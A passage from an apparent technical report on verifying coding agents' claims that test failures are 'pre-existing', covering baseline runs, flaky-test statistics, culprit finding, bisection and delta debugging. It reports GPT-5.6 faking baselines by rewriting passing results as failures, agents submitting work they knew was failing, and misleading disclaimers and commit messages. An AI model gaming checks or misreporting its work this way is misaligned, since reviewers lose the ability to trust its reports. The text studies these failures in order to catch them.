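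Comparing error messages reveals a second defect only if the first fault goes away. If the server comes back before the second run, the test fails with a wrong total instead of a timeout, and the reviewer can see that something else is wrong. The reviewer still can't tell whether the wrong total is old or new, because the run on the starting code timed out before reaching that point. To find out, the reviewer can remove the first fault on both sides, for example by replacing the server with a local stand-in, and rerun the test in both directories. If the starting code now passes and the patched code doesn't, the patch added the second defect.

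Error messages can also differ for trivial reasons. Line numbers shift when someone edits a file, and timestamps and memory addresses change on every run. The parts worth comparing are the type of error, the values in the failed check, and where the program failed.

Automatic checks tend to miss masked defects. The BOBA grader counts a regression only when a test passed on the code the agent received, so an agent can add a second fault to a test that was already failing without changing the count. Yet agents introduced new failures at 15.8% of requests that began with an earlier failure still in place, compared with 6.6% of requests that began with none. The comparison isn't controlled, since the broken repositories were also further along in their chains. It is still a reason to look more closely at a new failure when the test suite was already failing, which is when the claim that a failure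 is "pre-existing" is easiest to believe.

### When part of the patch leaks into the baseline

A baseline run is misleading if the agent's changes are still present. Agents often set their edits aside with `git stash`, which by default leaves newly created files in place. If e3 and e6 both created new files, those files would remain after the stash and make it look as if T2 was already failing before the agent's edits.

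*TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, has its agent return the repository to the recorded starting commit before and after validating a set of tests. `git restore` resets tracked files, and `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and folders, which `git stash` leaves in place by default.

`git clean -fd` does not delete files that Git is set to ignore, such as caches, compiled code, local databases and private settings. If the agent changed one of these files, the change carries over into the baseline. Adding the `-x` option deletes ignored files too, but that can remove a settings file the test needs. The test then fails on the starting code, and the disclaimer again looks true.

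A separate directory solves most of these problems but introduces another. Python developers often install a project in "editable" mode, which stores a pointer to the source directory instead of a copy of the code. Tests run from the baseline directory may then follow the pointer and import the agent's version. T2 would fail in both directories with identical messages because both runs used the same patched code. The BOBA team guards against this with a scripted check that imports come from the intended directory.

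A reviewer can also check the baseline for changes from the patch. If the patch adds a working feature, a test of that feature should fail on the starting code. If the test passes, the baseline includes some of the patch, and the other baseline results are unreliable.

Leaks of this kind are accidents, but a baseline can also be faked. While building their benchmark, the BOBA team had GPT-5.6 repair test environments that would not build properly. An environment qualified only if the tests for each new feature failed before the change and passed after it. The team later found that some repaired environments contained code that intercepted a passing result on the starting code and rewrote it as a failure. They dropped all 32 environments in which they found this or similar manipulation, and rebuilt the checker to run in a separate container. GPT-5.6 was not denying that it had caused a failure,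 but the false result it produced is the kind that would support such a denial. A baseline run is therefore more trustworthy if the agent under review does not control the environment in which it runs.

### Which version counts as the starting code

Even a perfect baseline run shows only whether the test failed at one commit, so it can't rule out that the agent caused the failure in an earlier session.

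Suppose a human makes commit h1, and then an agent makes a1 and a2 in an earlier session. The human then makes h2, and the agent makes a3. The current session starts from a3. The table shows the result of a baseline run at four points in this history, depending on which change broke the test.

| What broke the test | At h1, just before any agent work | At a1, the first agent commit | At h2, the last human commit | At a3, the session start |
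|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human, by h1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Agent commit a1 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Agent commit a2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Human commit h2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Agent commit a3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The current patch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A baseline at the session start correctly tests whether the current patch caused the failure, but it misses everything the agent broke in earlier sessions. The last human commit is a better choice if the agent has done all the work since then. Here it catches a3 but misses a1 and a2, because the human built on top of them. The commit just before the agent's first commit, h1, catches everything the agent broke. Using the agent's first commit instead would miss anything broken by the changes in that commit.

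The drawback of using h1 is that it also catches failures the human caused. A test that passes at h1 and fails now could have broken in any commit since, and the rows for a2 and h2 are identical. Telling them apart requires searching the commits in between and having reliable records of who wrote what, but an agent may commit under the developer's name.

The session start is the right baseline for checking the claim "my patch did not cause this", and h1, at the other end of the history, is the right one for checking "this has nothing to do with the agent".

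BOBA shows how much this choice matters. It uses 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from 140 Python repositories. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code the previous request had left. After every request, a grader ran hidden tests on both the code the agent had received and the code it submitted. For each of the ten models, 37% to 55% of the first failures in the chains were regressions. Most of the others were new features that didn't work.

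In 1,111 of 1,251 cases, the tests that broke belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, and in only 126 did they come solely from the human developers' original repository. Among regressions that were a chain's first failure, the nearest earlier request whose tests broke was a median of three requests back, and in 35% of cases it was five or more back. A baseline run at the start of the current request still catches these regressions when they happen, because the tests passed on the code the agent received.

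A failure introduced during one request can remain in the starting code for the next. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, depending on the model. In 14% to 28% of all requests, the agent started from code with at least one earlier failure and left at least one unfixed. An agent that ran a baseline then would find the test already failing and could truthfully say so. But the failure would have come from the chain, not from the human developers, because the team excluded original tests that never passed in the test environment.

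The agents never saw the hidden tests, so these figures don't show them disclaiming anything. One of the team's traced examples does include a disclaimer, in the request described earlier where GPT-5.6 redesigned something it had built. Before submitting, the agent reported that the wider suite passed apart from "two preexisting unrelated progress-rendering failures". Those two failures may well have been preexisting, but the redesign also broke two hidden tests, which stayed broken for the rest of the chain. Running the two visible failures on the starting code would not have revealed this, because a baseline run only shows whether the tests being run already failed before the change.

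### The same check in production at Google

Google runs the failing test on the starting code before its repair agent begins work. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which repairs failing tests after a developer has prepared a change but before it enters the shared code. Google's testing system runs every test that depends on the change and passes any failures to FlowAgent. Filters then select which failures the agent should attempt.

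One filter skips tests that already fail in the shared repository, and another skips known flaky tests. Others exclude failed builds, changes made by automated tools, changes the developer has since modified, certain file types such as images, and changes with more than 100 files or 1,000 lines. The filters are partly meant to spare developers suggestions about failures they didn't cause.

In this arrangement, ordinary software has already removed the old failures, so the language model has no chance to disclaim one. The check also takes little extra work for a company that keeps test results for its shared code, since the baseline result may already be on file. But the filter has the weaknesses described above. It ignores a test that already fails, even if the new change adds a second defect to it, and it treats a failure that an agent caused last month as old once someone has merged the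 faulty code.

Between October 2025 and the paper's publication, 2,567,829 changes had failing tests, and the filters removed 1,785,955 of them (70%). Ziftci and colleagues do not report how many each filter removed, so the share due to old failures is unknown. It could be small, because the 70% also includes every automated change and every very large one.

In some projects, pre-existing failures should be rare. Before settling on the method of restoring tests, Anand looked for tests that a commit had left unedited and that passed before it and failed after it. Anand found none among 1,005 candidates from well-maintained Python libraries, because these projects run their tests automatically and block any commit that breaks one. If an agent starts from a merged commit in such a project and reports a "pre-existing" failure, the most likely explanation, other than the agent's own changes, is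 a difference between the agent's machine and the project's test server, such as a missing network connection. If the agent can't name such a difference, it is worth running the failing test on the starting code.

### How many regressions there are to catch

The case for routine baseline runs also depends on how often agents break working code. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) measured this on 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real Python projects. The benchmark lists the pass-to-pass tests for each task, so their baseline results are known in advance.

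Without help, their agent produced 86 patches, which broke 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests (6.08%). Two patches to the astronomy library astropy caused more than 70% of this breakage by breaking all 402 of their pass-to-pass tests. Of the 86 patches, 26 (30.2%) broke at least one test. This percentage is more useful to a reviewer than the 6.08% because it gives the chance that a given patch from this agent has broken something.

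Alonso and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing the damage:

| What the agent received | Pass-to-pass tests broken | Patches that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6.08% | 26 of 86 |
| Instructions to write tests first | 9.94% | 25 of 75 |
| The same approach, plus a map of which tests cover which files | 1.82% | 25 of 74 |

The agent broke far fewer tests with the map, but about as many of its patches broke at least one. Telling it to write tests first, without saying which existing tests were at risk, made the results worse. Alonso and colleagues attribute this partly to the long instructions, which took up room that a small model needed for the code.

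These rates are probably too high for today's leading agents, because the model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware. In a second trial with a different small model and 25 tasks, no patch broke a pass-to-pass test, with or without the map, but the agent produced few patches.

BOBA's estimate is more current, since its ten models include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models caused regressions in 1,403 of 55,545 requests (2.5%). This low rate adds up over a project. Over 20 requests, the share of attempts that broke a passing test at least once ranged from 23% for Opus 5.5 to 43% for Kimi K3.

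Agents also sometimes see a genuine failure and submit anyway. The team examined 300 requests from earlier runs of five models where the agent had submitted its work as complete but the work failed the hidden tests. In at least 43 of them (14%), a test that failed in grading had also appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was failing the last time it appeared there. The team did not record what the agents said about these failures, or how many of the tests had passed on the starting code. Running the tests from those 43 requests on the starting code would show which failures were new.

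## Telling flaky tests from real regressions

T3, the flaky test in the running example, fails one run in ten with or without the patch. If it fails after the agent's edits and a reviewer runs it once on the starting code, there is a 90% chance that it will pass and the reviewer will wrongly conclude that the patch broke it.

### How many reruns are enough

One option is to keep running T3 on the starting code until it fails there too. A test with failure rate p fails at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For T3, this probability first exceeds 95% at 29 runs.

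Rerunning the patched code and looking for a pass takes much less compute. T3 passes nine runs in ten, so three reruns give a 99.9% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.1³). One pass shows that the patch does not break the test outright. T2 fails on every rerun because e3 and e6 are always present.

Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, found the same asymmetry on a large scale. They ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky tests out of 876,186 (0.86%). When a flaky test failed, one rerun was usually enough for a 95% chance of a pass. But to be 95% sure that a passing test was not flaky, a developer would have to run it about 170 times. (Both figures leave out tests that depend on the order in which the suite runs.)

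A test that fails on every rerun may still be flaky. *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that reruns can prove that a failure is flaky but not that it is real, since the next run might pass. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the rerun feature of Maven, a Java build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures.

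### When the patch makes a test flakier

A pass on a rerun also doesn't rule out that the patch made the test fail more often. Suppose T3 had failed 1% of the time on the starting code and fails 10% of the time with the patch. To detect the increase, the reviewer has to estimate the failure rate on both versions and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each version is

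n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the patch. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | about 30 |
| 1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |

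If the test takes two seconds, the runs in the middle row take under seven minutes in total and those in the last row about 45. Small increases in flakiness therefore take a long time to detect, and a reviewer will usually have to leave them undetected.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference in failure rates at least as large as the one observed if the patch had no effect. For one failure in 100 runs before the patch and ten in 100 after, that probability is about 1%. A reviewer who compares many tests should use a threshold stricter than 5%, because at 5%, 20 unaffected tests would produce up to one false alarm on average.

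Wendler and Winter (2024), in *Regression-Test History Data for Flaky-Test Research*, ran the tests of several Java projects 30 times at every commit and found 31 tests whose results differed significantly between commits. Their data also shows why it helps to record the error message. One test in a logging library expected a count of 10,000. At some commits it passed on some runs and failed on others, but at one commit it failed all 30 times, with a different count each time, from 5,235 to 9,669. A record of only passes and failures would make this look like a deterministic break.

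### Why a flaky history does not excuse a failure

Agents and developers may skip the reruns and dismiss a failure because the test has been unreliable before. The largest study of this habit is on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) collected test results from 10,000 consecutive builds over nine months. They trained a common type of flaky-test predictor, which uses the words in a test's code, on the first 8,000 builds and applied it to the failures in the last 2,000.

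The predictor labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky (1,768 of 2,320). It still scored well on the usual measure, since 99.2% of the failures it labelled flaky were flaky. That score was high because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by 94 to 1. A predictor that called every failure flaky would have scored 98.9%.

A flaky history doesn't explain most of the 76.2%. Only 463 of the 1,768 mislabelled failures came from tests that had flaked during the training period, and the predictor was just wrong about the rest. There is better evidence that flaky tests also catch real faults. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in some build, 897 (38.3%) flaked in another. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds where real faults showed up, every test that caught one had also flaked before, so a team that ignored tests with a flaky past would have had no warning.

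The weak point is how Chromium decides that a failure is real. Its test system reruns a failing test up to five times and treats the failure as real if every run fails. A flaky test that fails nine times in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five reruns. The data contains about 1.8 million flaky failures and 17,171 supposedly real ones. If just one flaky failure in 200 were misclassified as real, about 9,000 of those 17,171 would be flakes. In their 2021 study, the same researchers suspected that tests that failed persistently soon after flaking had been misclassified in this way.

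Wendler and Winter's smaller dataset, with 30 runs per commit, suggests that the 2023 interpretation is at least partly right. They found five flaky tests that also detected real regressions. One of these tests was flaky just before a regression, caught the regression, and was flaky just after the developers fixed it in the next commit. If T3 were such a test, an agent that wrote "T3 is known to be flaky" could be dismissing a real break.

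Reading a test's code can't replace running it when checking whether the test is flaky. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training struggled to recognise flaky tests from the test code alone. Some causes, such as a fixed waiting time, are visible in that code, but a missing setup or cleanup step may be apparent only from the program under test.

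### Matching failure messages at SAP HANA

The error message is better evidence of whether a failure is flaky than the test's name, because it describes the particular failure. In *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*, An, Yoon and colleagues (2023) compared error messages from tests of SAP HANA, a large commercial database. One test failed in 54 test runs over six months. In 52 of them the cause was the same refused database connection, and the messages were identical except for the network addresses. The other two failures needed a separate explanation, which a developer who assumed the test was just flaky would not have looked for.

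The method builds a library of messages from failures that reruns have shown to be flaky. It replaces every number in a message with a placeholder so that differing addresses and dates don't prevent a match. It also reduces the stack trace to file and function names. If a new failure matches the library, the method labels it flaky without a rerun. Otherwise, it reruns the tests three times and adds the message to the library if a rerun passes.

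An and colleagues simulated this on 13,168 failures. At the best setting, the method recognised 76% of the flaky failures. About 96% of the failures it called flaky were flaky, compared with 75% if it had called every failure flaky. These figures imply that it also classified about 9% of the failures labelled real as flaky, a far smaller share than the Chromium predictor did, though the two systems are too different for a strict comparison. The true share is probably somewhat lower. Of the 82 apparent mistakes that occurred at every setting, the team could rerun 24, and all 24 turned out to be flaky.

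The genuine mistakes mostly involved vague messages, such as a statement that a test had failed with no further detail. The team had already excluded many failures with missing or uninformative messages, and the 13,168 failures were 22% of all those in the period.

Alshammari and colleagues tested a similar method on 22 open-source Java projects, using artificial bugs to produce the real failures. Between 0% and 100% of the failures it labeled flaky actually were, depending on the project. It did worst where most failures were generic assertion errors, which appear whenever a result differs from the expected one. "Unknown host" errors seem to point clearly to the network, and they were overwhelmingly flaky across the whole dataset, but in three projects they occurred only in real failures. An agent that blames the network for such an error should therefore show that the same error occurred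 in that project without its patch.

### Updating the odds after each run

At Google, many changes can enter the shared code between two runs of a test. When the test then fails, the company has to work out which change is the culprit, or whether the failure was a flake. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to each suspect change and to the possibility that there is no culprit, then updates these probabilities after every run.

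Suppose a test passed before changes c1 to c4 and failed after them, and its past results suggest that it fails 10% of the time for no reason. The culprit could be any one of the four changes, or there may be none, and each of these five possibilities starts at 20%. The algorithm first runs the test on the code as of c2, and the test fails. If c1 or c2 is the culprit, this failure was certain. If c3 or c4 is the culprit, or there is none, it had a 10% chance. The algorithm multiplies each possibility's probability by the chance of the failure under that possibility (1 or 0.1), then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

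| Evidence so far | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails at c2 | 43% | 43% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Then passes at c1 | 0% | 77% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Then fails at c2 again | 0% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The pass at c1 rules out c1, because the algorithm assumes that a broken test never passes. If the last run had passed instead, the probability of c2 would also have dropped to zero, leaving c3, c4 and "no culprit" at one third each. To choose where to run the test next, the algorithm adds up the probabilities, starting from the oldest change, until the total reaches half. It runs the test at the change where that happens, or at the one just before it if that earlier change is untested and could still be the culprit.

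In production, Google gives a higher starting probability to changes in files closer to the test in the build system, and it uses the test's history to set the starting probability of "no culprit". Henderson and colleagues evaluated the algorithm on 13,600 test failures, about 40% of which were flakes. When there was a real culprit, the algorithm was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for an ordinary binary search without reruns. Its advantage was much larger when the failure was a flake, which is the case that matters when an agent correctly denies causing a failure.

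The same calculation works for a single patch, with "the patch" and "no culprit" as the only two possibilities. If the test normally fails 10% of the time, each failure on the patched code multiplies the odds that the patch is to blame by ten. After three failures of T2, even odds become 1,000 to 1. A single pass rules out the patch, which is correct for T3 as originally described but wrong if the patch raised T3's failure rate from 1% to 10%. *Git Bayesect* (2026), by the developer hauntsaninja, presents a tool for that harder problem. The tool looks for the commit where a failure rate changed, and the user doesn't need to know either rate in advance.

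### Separating environment faults from the patch

This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent, but faults in the environment often break that assumption. Gruber and colleagues traced 28% of their flaky tests to the machines that ran them, for example because a library failed to install or a disk was full. These failures came in bulk, with every run on one machine failing within a short period. Three quick reruns of T3 on such a machine would all fail, and the patch would appear to be the cause. To identify these faults, the team split 200 runs into ten batches, hours apart and on different machines. If a test's results varied between batches but never within one, they attributed the flakiness to the infrastructure.

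A reviewer can alternate between runs of the patched and baseline versions. If all the patched runs come first and a server outage ends before the baseline runs begin, the patch will appear to have caused the failures. When Google checks a change suspected of breaking a test, it looks for a pass on the old version both before and after a failure on the new one, and repeats the check 17 hours later in case the result depends on when the test runs.

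A controlled container removes many of these differences. (A container is an isolated environment with its own files and libraries.) The reviewer starts one for each version from the same image and gives both the same conditions:

- **Network and services:** Block outside connections in both containers, and provide identical local stand-ins for any service the test needs.
- **Clock:** Set the same time in both. One test that Gruber and colleagues found failed whenever a job that ran every five minutes was due within the next second.
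- **Test order:** Run the whole suite in the same order in both.

Test order accounted for 59% of the flaky tests in the Python study. Most of these tests failed when an earlier test left behind altered data, and passed when run alone. If the agent adds a test that leaves such data behind, T3 may fail in the full suite but pass alone on both versions. The reviewer would then call T3 flaky even though the patch caused the failure.

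If the test still fails only with the patch when both versions run in identical containers, the environment is unlikely to be the cause. If both versions pass, the environment contributed to the original failure, but the patch may have too. For example, an agent that deletes a retry can make a test fail whenever the network is slow, and a container with a stand-in that always responds quickly would hide this. The reviewer should add the same delay to both containers and check whether only the patched version fails.

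The agent may have caused the environment fault itself, perhaps by filling the disk or leaving a server running on a port the test needs. The patched code would then pass the test in a fresh container, and only the trajectory would show that the agent caused the failure.

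## Finding the edit that broke the test: bisection and delta debugging

A baseline run shows that the patch broke T2, but not which of its eight edits did. A developer needs to know which edits are responsible to repair the damage without undoing the whole patch. Knowing this also helps check a claim that someone else's edit caused the failure, because one before-and-after comparison can't separate two people's changes. Bisection and delta debugging both find the responsible edits by running the test on versions of the code that contain only some of the edits.

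### Bisection

Bisection is a binary search through an ordered series of versions. It starts with a version where the test passes and a later one where it fails, then runs the test on the version halfway between them. The result shows which half contains the switch from pass to fail, and the search repeats on that half. Git provides this search as `git bisect`, and `git bisect run` automates it with a script that runs the test.

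Each run halves the number of edits that could have broken the test, so a search through n edits takes about log₂(n) runs. Eight edits take three runs, and 1,000 commits take about ten.

Suppose version 4 is the starting code plus e1 to e4, version 5 adds e5, and so on. T2 fails only while e3 and e6 are both present, so the search goes as follows:

| Run | Version | T2 | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
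| 1 | 4 | Passes | e5, e6, e7, e8 |
| 2 | 6 | Fails | e5, e6 |
| 3 | 5 | Passes | e6 |

The search identifies e6 because it completed the harmful combination, but e6 alone does not break the test. If e6 had come before e3, the search would have identified e3. If a colleague wrote e6 and the agent wrote e3, bisection implicates the colleague, and the agent appears blameless. One more run, on a version with e6 but without e3, would show that the colleague's edit is harmless alone.

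Bisection relies on three assumptions:

- **The result switches only once.** Suppose that e2 also breaks T2 and e5 repairs that damage, before e6 combines with e3 to break the test again. The search finds that version 4 fails, version 2 fails and version 1 passes, so it names e2. That edit did break T2 for a while, but it is not why T2 fails now.
- **Every version runs.** If a version can't be tested, the script can return the exit code 125, which tells Git to skip it. When the skipped versions are next to the culprit, the search ends with several suspects instead of one.
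- **The test is stable.** One flaky result sends the search into the wrong half, which is why Google's culprit finder works with probabilities.

Bisection works best on a history of real commits. In the earlier example where a human and an agent took turns, a baseline run could not show whether the agent's commit a2 or the human's next commit h2 had broken a test. Running the test on a2 does show this, because it fails there if the agent broke it and passes if the human did.

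### Splitting one large patch into runnable versions

Within a single session, an agent often leaves one large patch and no history to search. The trajectory records the edits in order, but many intermediate states are half-finished code that doesn't run.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a system that creates a commit history after the changes have been made. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a small patch that switches a program's default storage from "local" to "sqlite". One edit replaces "local" with "sqlite" in a list of storage types, and another changes the default setting. With only one of these edits applied, the program looks up a default that isn't in the list and crashes on loading. The two edits therefore have to stay in one commit, while an unrelated change to the logging can have its own.

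RucTangle works in four steps:

1. A language model groups the changes by purpose and proposes an ordered list of commits, each with a message.
2. The system applies the commits one at a time. After each, it checks whether pytest can find and load the project's tests. The tests don't have to pass.
3. If a version fails this check, the system tries a different order. If that doesn't help, the model gets the error message and up to two more sessions to regroup the changes. As a last resort, the system merges the offending commit with the ones after it until the code runs.
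4. The system runs the broken tests on the versions that `git bisect` selects, and records the commit that the search names.

The final code is always identical to the original patch.

Jiang and colleagues compared RucTangle with four other ways of splitting a patch, on 131 patches written by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. Every version in RucTangle's histories could run, while 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories from the other methods contained at least one version that could not. RucTangle split all but 0.8% of the patches, so it rarely achieved this trivially by leaving a patch whole. Its median history had eight commits. Splitting a patch took about four and a half minutes on average, not counting the search.

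The same comparison has some bearing on the assumption of a single switch. On average, 1.7% of the tests that passed on the finished code broke at some point along a RucTangle history, compared with 16.4% to 32.4% for the other methods. A search through RucTangle's versions should therefore run into fewer temporary failures, but this figure excludes tests that fail on the finished code, which are the ones that matter for a search.

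To find out whether such histories are useful, Jiang and colleagues built an evaluation called TangleEval. They collected 453 patches from six agents. Each patch had caused passing tests to fail. Two other models then tried to repair the damage, with three attempts per patch. A repair counted as successful only if all the broken tests passed again and no other test broke.

| What the repairing model received | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nemotron |
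|---|---|---|
| No history | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| History from Armchr | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| History from Atomizer | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| History from RucTangle, plus the commit named by bisection | 31.3% | 36.0% |

The benefit was less consistent for four more models, which each made one attempt at 150 of the patches. Two improved, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 61.3%, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 75 successful repairs to 73. All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle, but five also broke other tests more often. GPT-6 Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of its attempts, up from 70.7%, but caused new ones in 43.3%, up from 34.0%.

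Bisection finished for at least 434 of the 453 patches, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how often it found the right commit. They also tested the system only as a whole, so the gains could come from the identified commit, the better history, or both. Each search returns only one commit, even when different edits broke different tests.

A fairly quick check would be to remove the named commit's changes from the full patch and rerun the broken tests. If they pass, that commit was necessary for the failures. The check isn't always possible, because later commits may depend on the one removed.

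A misleading commit message can undo the benefit of a correct search. In one case, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, which broke eight tests. Bisection found the commit with the deletion, but the model that split the patch had called the line breaks "redundant" in the commit message, saying that other code already handled them. Nemotron restored the deleted code in all three of its attempts. Qwen also found the deletion and repeatedly proposed reversing it, but it kept returning to the message and considering whether to change the tests instead. In one attempt, it ran out of steps without editing anything. The message wasn't written to deny responsibility, but it had the same effect as a false disclaimer.

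### Delta debugging

Delta debugging treats the edits as an unordered set and runs the test on different subsets. The method goes back to *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999). A new release of the GNU debugger, with 178,000 lines changed since the previous one, had stopped working with Zeller's graphical front end. Zeller's prototype traced the failure to a single change within a few hours.

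The best-known version of the algorithm, ddmin, comes from *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000), which used it to shrink inputs that crash a program. The same procedure works on the edits in a patch. It starts with all the edits and divides them into n = 2 parts.

1. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part, set n back to 2 and start again.
2. If every part passes, test the complements, each of which contains everything except one part. If a complement fails, discard the part it leaves out, reduce n by one (but not below 2) and start again.
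3. If no complement fails either, double n, up to one part per edit, and start again. If every part is already a single edit, stop.

For T2, the algorithm makes these runs, leaving out any it has already made:

| Current edits | New runs | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|
| e1 to e8, in halves | e1–e4 passes, e5–e8 passes | All eight |
| e1 to e8, in pairs | All four pairs pass. Without e1 and e2, the test fails | e3 to e8 |
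| e3 to e8, in pairs | Without e5 and e6, it passes. Without e7 and e8, it fails | e3 to e6 |
| e3 to e6, singly | All four edits pass alone. Without e3, it passes. Without e4, it fails | e3, e5, e6 |
| e3, e5, e6, singly | Without e5, it fails | e3, e6 |

The algorithm stops there because the test has already passed with e3 alone and with e6 alone. It takes 16 runs, compared with three for bisection, but it finds both edits.

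Zeller's original algorithm is faster here. When both halves of a set pass, it searches each half while keeping the other half in place. In the 1999 paper's example, changes 3 and 6 out of eight cause a failure only together, exactly as in T2, and the algorithm finds both in seven runs. However, it relies on stronger assumptions than ddmin does, including that only one combination of edits causes the failure.

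The result of ddmin is always 1-minimal. A failing set c is 1-minimal if removing any single edit x makes the failure go away:

test(c) = fail, and test(c \ {x}) ≠ fail for every x in c

A 1-minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest set that fails the test. Suppose three edits each reverse the sign of a total. With all three in place, the sign is wrong and the test fails. Removing any one edit leaves two reversals, which cancel out, so the set of three is 1-minimal. Yet any of the edits would also break the test alone. Ruling out every smaller failing set would require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n edits.

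In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n runs, which is 88 for eight edits. The median patch in TangleEval had 24 separate blocks of changed lines, which would take up to 648 runs, or about three hours at 17 seconds each. If a single edit causes the failure regardless of the others, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂(n) runs. In practice, it tends to need far fewer runs than the worst case. When Hildebrandt and Zeller used it to reduce a 755-character program that crashed a compiler to 77 characters, it took about 730 runs, compared with a worst case of more than 570,000.

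### Subsets that do not run

An arbitrary subset of edits is even less likely to run than a version from the middle of a history. Delta debugging therefore allows a third result besides pass and fail, called unresolved. Zeller lists three causes: an edit may not apply without an earlier one, the program may not build, or it may build but not run well enough for the test to produce a pass or a fail.

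The ddmin algorithm keeps a smaller set only if it reproduces the original failure, so an unresolved result never counts as a failure. Suppose the storage patch also contains a bug that produces a wrong total, and the change to the default setting crashes the program if applied alone. A script that treats every crash as a failure would reduce the patch to that one change and report it as the cause of the wrong total. The script should check for the same error message, as a baseline run does.

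Unresolved results also slow the search because they rule out nothing. Zeller suggests keeping related edits together, such as those in the same function or those that mention the same names. If every edit depends on all the earlier ones, the only subsets worth testing are the successive versions, and delta debugging becomes a binary search like bisection.

### Edits that hide one another

Delta debugging is most efficient when failures are monotone, meaning that if a set of edits breaks the test, every set containing those edits does too. So if a set passes, all of its subsets also pass. In the T2 search, eight of the 16 runs tested subsets of sets that had already passed, such as e3 alone after e1 to e4 had passed. An algorithm that always assumed monotonicity would have skipped those runs and found e3 and e6 in eight.

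But an edit can repair damage done by another, so a larger set of edits may pass where a smaller one fails. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, propose a compromise. Their method keeps a score that rises when results fit the assumption of monotonicity and falls when they violate it. It skips each seemingly unnecessary run with a probability based on that score. The method took 59.2% less time than Chisel and 22.0% less than ProbDD, two earlier tools, and its final results were slightly smaller. Tao and Xue measured this on shrinking whole programs, so the savings on an agent's patch could be different.

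Skipping runs saves time, but ddmin can still return an edit that doesn't explain the final failure. When e2 breaks T2, e5 repairs it, and e3 and e6 then break it again, ddmin first tests e1 to e4. This set fails because it contains e2 without the repair. ddmin narrows the set to e2 and stops. The result is 1-minimal, and e2 does break the starting code, but removing e2 from the full patch would leave T2 failing.

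### Edits that each break the test alone

Removing the edit found by the search also fails to fix T2 if e3 and e6 are each enough to break it. Bisection and ddmin both stop after finding e3. An agent that then removes e3 and sees T2 still fail because of e6 has run a genuine test, but it misreads the result if it concludes that e3 was harmless.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that covers this situation. Applied to a patch, it means roughly that an edit is a cause if, with some other edits left out, the test would fail with the edit and pass without it. With e6 left out, T2 fails with e3 and passes without it, so e3 is a cause. By the same reasoning, e6 is a cause too. The result doesn't depend on e1, whichever other edits are left out, so e1 is not a cause.

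A further condition excludes edits whose damage another edit has already repaired. With the edit in place, the test must fail whether one leaves out all the chosen edits or only some of them. To make T2 depend on e2 in the repair example, one has to leave out the repair (e5) and also e3 or e6. But leaving out only e3 makes T2 pass with e2 still in place, because e5 has undone the damage. So e2 is not a cause of the current failure.

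| How the edits interact | Bisection names | ddmin returns | Causes by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| e3 and e6 break T2 only together | e6 | e3 and e6 | e3 and e6 |
| e3 and e6 each break T2 alone | e3 | e3 | e3 and e6 |
| e2 breaks T2, e5 repairs it, then e3 and e6 together break it again | e2 | e2 | e3 and e6 |

A reviewer can tell these cases apart with a few more runs. For a failure with several independent causes, Zeller advises undoing the changes the search has found and searching again. The reviewer repeats this until the test passes, then restores each removed edit on its own. If e3 and e6 each break T2, the test fails again when either one is restored. In the repair example, the reviewer removes e2, e3 and e6, and T2 still passes when e2 is restored because e5 repairs it.

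"Pre-existing" is false in all three cases, so the verdict on the patch as a whole stays the same. The distinction between the cases matters when the edits have different authors. If a colleague wrote e6 while the agent was working, and each edit breaks T2 alone, the agent can truthfully report that the colleague's edit breaks the test even without its own patch. The report would still be misleading, because the agent's edit also breaks the test on its own.

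### Replaying an agent's steps

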